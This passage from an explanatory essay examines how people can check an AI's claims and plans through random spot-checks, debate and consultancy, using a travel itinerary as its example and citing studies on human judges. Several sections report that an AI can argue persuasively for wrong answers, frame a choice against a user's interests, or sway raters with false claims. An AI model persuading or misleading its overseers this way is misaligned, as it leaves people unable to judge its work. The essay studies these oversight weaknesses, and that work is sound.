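Later work tries to make each check reliable, whatever the AI writes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person tests an AI's claim with a series of small checks, rejecting it as soon as one fails and accepting it only after enough have passed. In one example, a conference organiser picks one of J requirements at random and checks it by comparing the schedule with the records for speakers and rooms. If the schedule has a conflict, the check has at least a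 1/J chance of finding it, however persuasive the AI is.

That guarantee can be weak. With 30 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would need 89 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding it:

1 − (29/30)^89 ≈ 0.95

It would be quicker to check all 30 requirements once. Random checks are more useful when a single check has a good chance of exposing any error, as some mathematical tests do. Each extra check also gives the person another chance to reject a correct claim by mistake.

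Combining small checks may also fail to produce a sound verdict. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Some judges spotted invalid arguments, but opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their own procedure only with AI models in both roles, so it is unknown how accurately people would carry out the checks.

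### What carries over to plans

Most of these experiments used a single claim or question with a known answer. When a question has two possible answers, the judge knows that exactly one is right and can compare the arguments for each. A plan may have no faults or several, and users, like the participants in He and colleagues' experiment, usually have no other plan to compare it with.

Debate could help reveal steps missing from a plan, which most displays and checklists handle badly. A critic rewarded for finding faults has a reason to point out that nobody has arranged the driving permit, and the traveller could confirm this within minutes. But if both sides are copies of one model, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, neither will mention a permit that the model has no information about.

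Dependence between steps is another difficulty. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that claims most published papers on a subject support an assumption. If the agent says that two-thirds of them do, but the true share is no more than half, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must be false examples, so checking one at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the error. If the agent instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false example could overturn the claim, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it.

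A plan in which every step must work can fail because of a single error. If the plan makes 25 claims and one is false, checking one claim at random has a 1 in 25 chance of finding the error. Li and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the critic can win by showing that an argument depends too heavily on each small part. A traveller checking an AI's itinerary could apply the same idea by asking for refundable bookings or a spare day. The traveller would need to know how much would go wrong if a claim were false, but not which claim is false.

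### Is approving a plan a form of consultancy?

Zhang and colleagues note that reviewing a single model's answer resembles consultancy more than debate, and the same applies to approving a plan. One AI presents a proposal, and the person can question it but hears from no opponent. The poor results for consultancy are therefore a warning for plan approval, particularly the finding that confidence rose but accuracy did not.

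The comparison with consultancy experiments is too pessimistic in one respect, because consultants in most experiments had to defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas a travel assistant normally tries to write a good plan. The consultancy used by Elasky and colleagues was closer to plan approval because the AI defended its own solution. Adding a critic still helped in three of five cases. Travellers can also search the web, which Carro and colleagues did not allow.

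In other respects, real users are worse off. They often have no second plan to compare, and they may not think to ask questions. Questions may not help much anyway. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer did. The AI had little overall advantage when it argued for the truth. Asking an assistant to justify step 3 of the Japan plan might therefore produce a convincing defence of the wrong rail pass rule.

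Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn which assistants to trust. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI, and could then change their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that was always wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so people had not learned to trust the accurate assistant more.

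People get some feedback on a plan when they follow it, but often late. The traveller finds out about the Nozomi surcharge at the station and about the permit at the hire desk. They may never learn that the plan cost more than it needed to.

### Can people judge the goals and tools judge the facts?

One response to these results is to let laypeople decide what they want and which compromises they accept, and have software, AI critics or experts judge whether the plan delivers that. Laypeople know their own wishes best, but people in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged unfamiliar facts only a little better than chance, even after a debate.

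The division also suits questions that have no single right answer. Michael and colleagues point out that when people put real questions to a debating system, any ambiguity has to be resolved according to their situation, values and goals. For example, whether a trip with three hotels is too tiring depends on the traveller, so an expert on Japan can't answer that for them.

The main objection is that people's goals depend on what they believe. A traveller may want a hire car because they assume that driving in Japan requires no preparation. If they learned that they needed a permit, they might prefer a bus tour. A system that records the wish for a car will then check the plan against a preference based on a mistake.

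Which facts matter also depends on the traveller's goals. To judge whether a late arrival is an error, a checker needs information about whether the traveller minds arriving at midnight. The traveller may not have thought about that before seeing the plan.

Whoever frames a choice can also influence the goal. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might persuade a judge to accept a version of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. An assistant that asks a traveler, "Would you rather save money or see more places?" makes it harder for them to think of a shorter, cheaper and less crowded trip.

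The traveller and the tools can still divide some of the work. Tools can check the sums and dates without knowing much about the traveller's tastes. For other decisions, they could list the consequences of each option, let the traveller choose, and then check the revised plan against that choice. But the traveller would have to trust the tools about the consequences, which are again a question of fact.

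The same difficulty affects training. Even if developers ask raters only whether a plan suits them, a false claim can make the plan seem more suitable. For example, a traveller on a tight budget will prefer the plan that wrongly lists the Nozomi as free.
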